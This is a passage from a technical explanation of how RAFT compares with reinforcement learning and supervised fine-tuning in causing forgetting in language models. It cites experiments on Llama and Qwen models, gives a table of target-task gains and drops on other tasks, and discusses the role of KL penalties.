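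RAFT should be closer to reinforcement learning than to ordinary supervised fine-tuning in how much forgetting it causes, at least with pass-or-fail rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a similar method that samples from the current model and fine-tunes only on correct answers. On science questions, it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, a preference method trained on fixed data, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the current model reduced forgetting whether or not the method also trained on wrong answers.

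RAFT refreshes its samples once per round rather than at every step. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. The table shows gains on the target task and drops on other tasks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

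| Target task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain, drop | Plain policy gradient: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Fine-tuning for two epochs on correct answers generated only by the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch, the Qwen models matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. They cite RAFT as an example of this approach. One large round of rejection sampling therefore may not give the same benefit, even though the data come from the model itself.

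That failure is surprising because the starting model's correct answers define the perfect policy closest to that model. Fitting those answers exactly would produce that policy, so the extra forgetting must come from how the network learns from a limited, increasingly outdated set of samples. Chen and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning usually needed a high learning rate to reach good accuracy, and that a lower rate reduced both forgetting and the accuracy gain.

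GRPO had a similar balance of gains and losses with an explicit KL penalty (coefficient 0.05) and without one, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. On-policy training may already keep the model close enough to its starting point that a modest penalty adds little. Chen and colleagues also report that the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so KL is useful as a warning of forgetting, but a low value does not guarantee that the model has forgotten little.

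Both studies used answers that a program could mark as correct, whereas RAFT's original form ranks answers by a learned reward and keeps changing the model even after all its answers are acceptable. The LLaMA-7B experiment gives only weak evidence about that case. Perplexity on human-preferred replies rose less under RAFT than under PPO, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether either model had lost unrelated skills.
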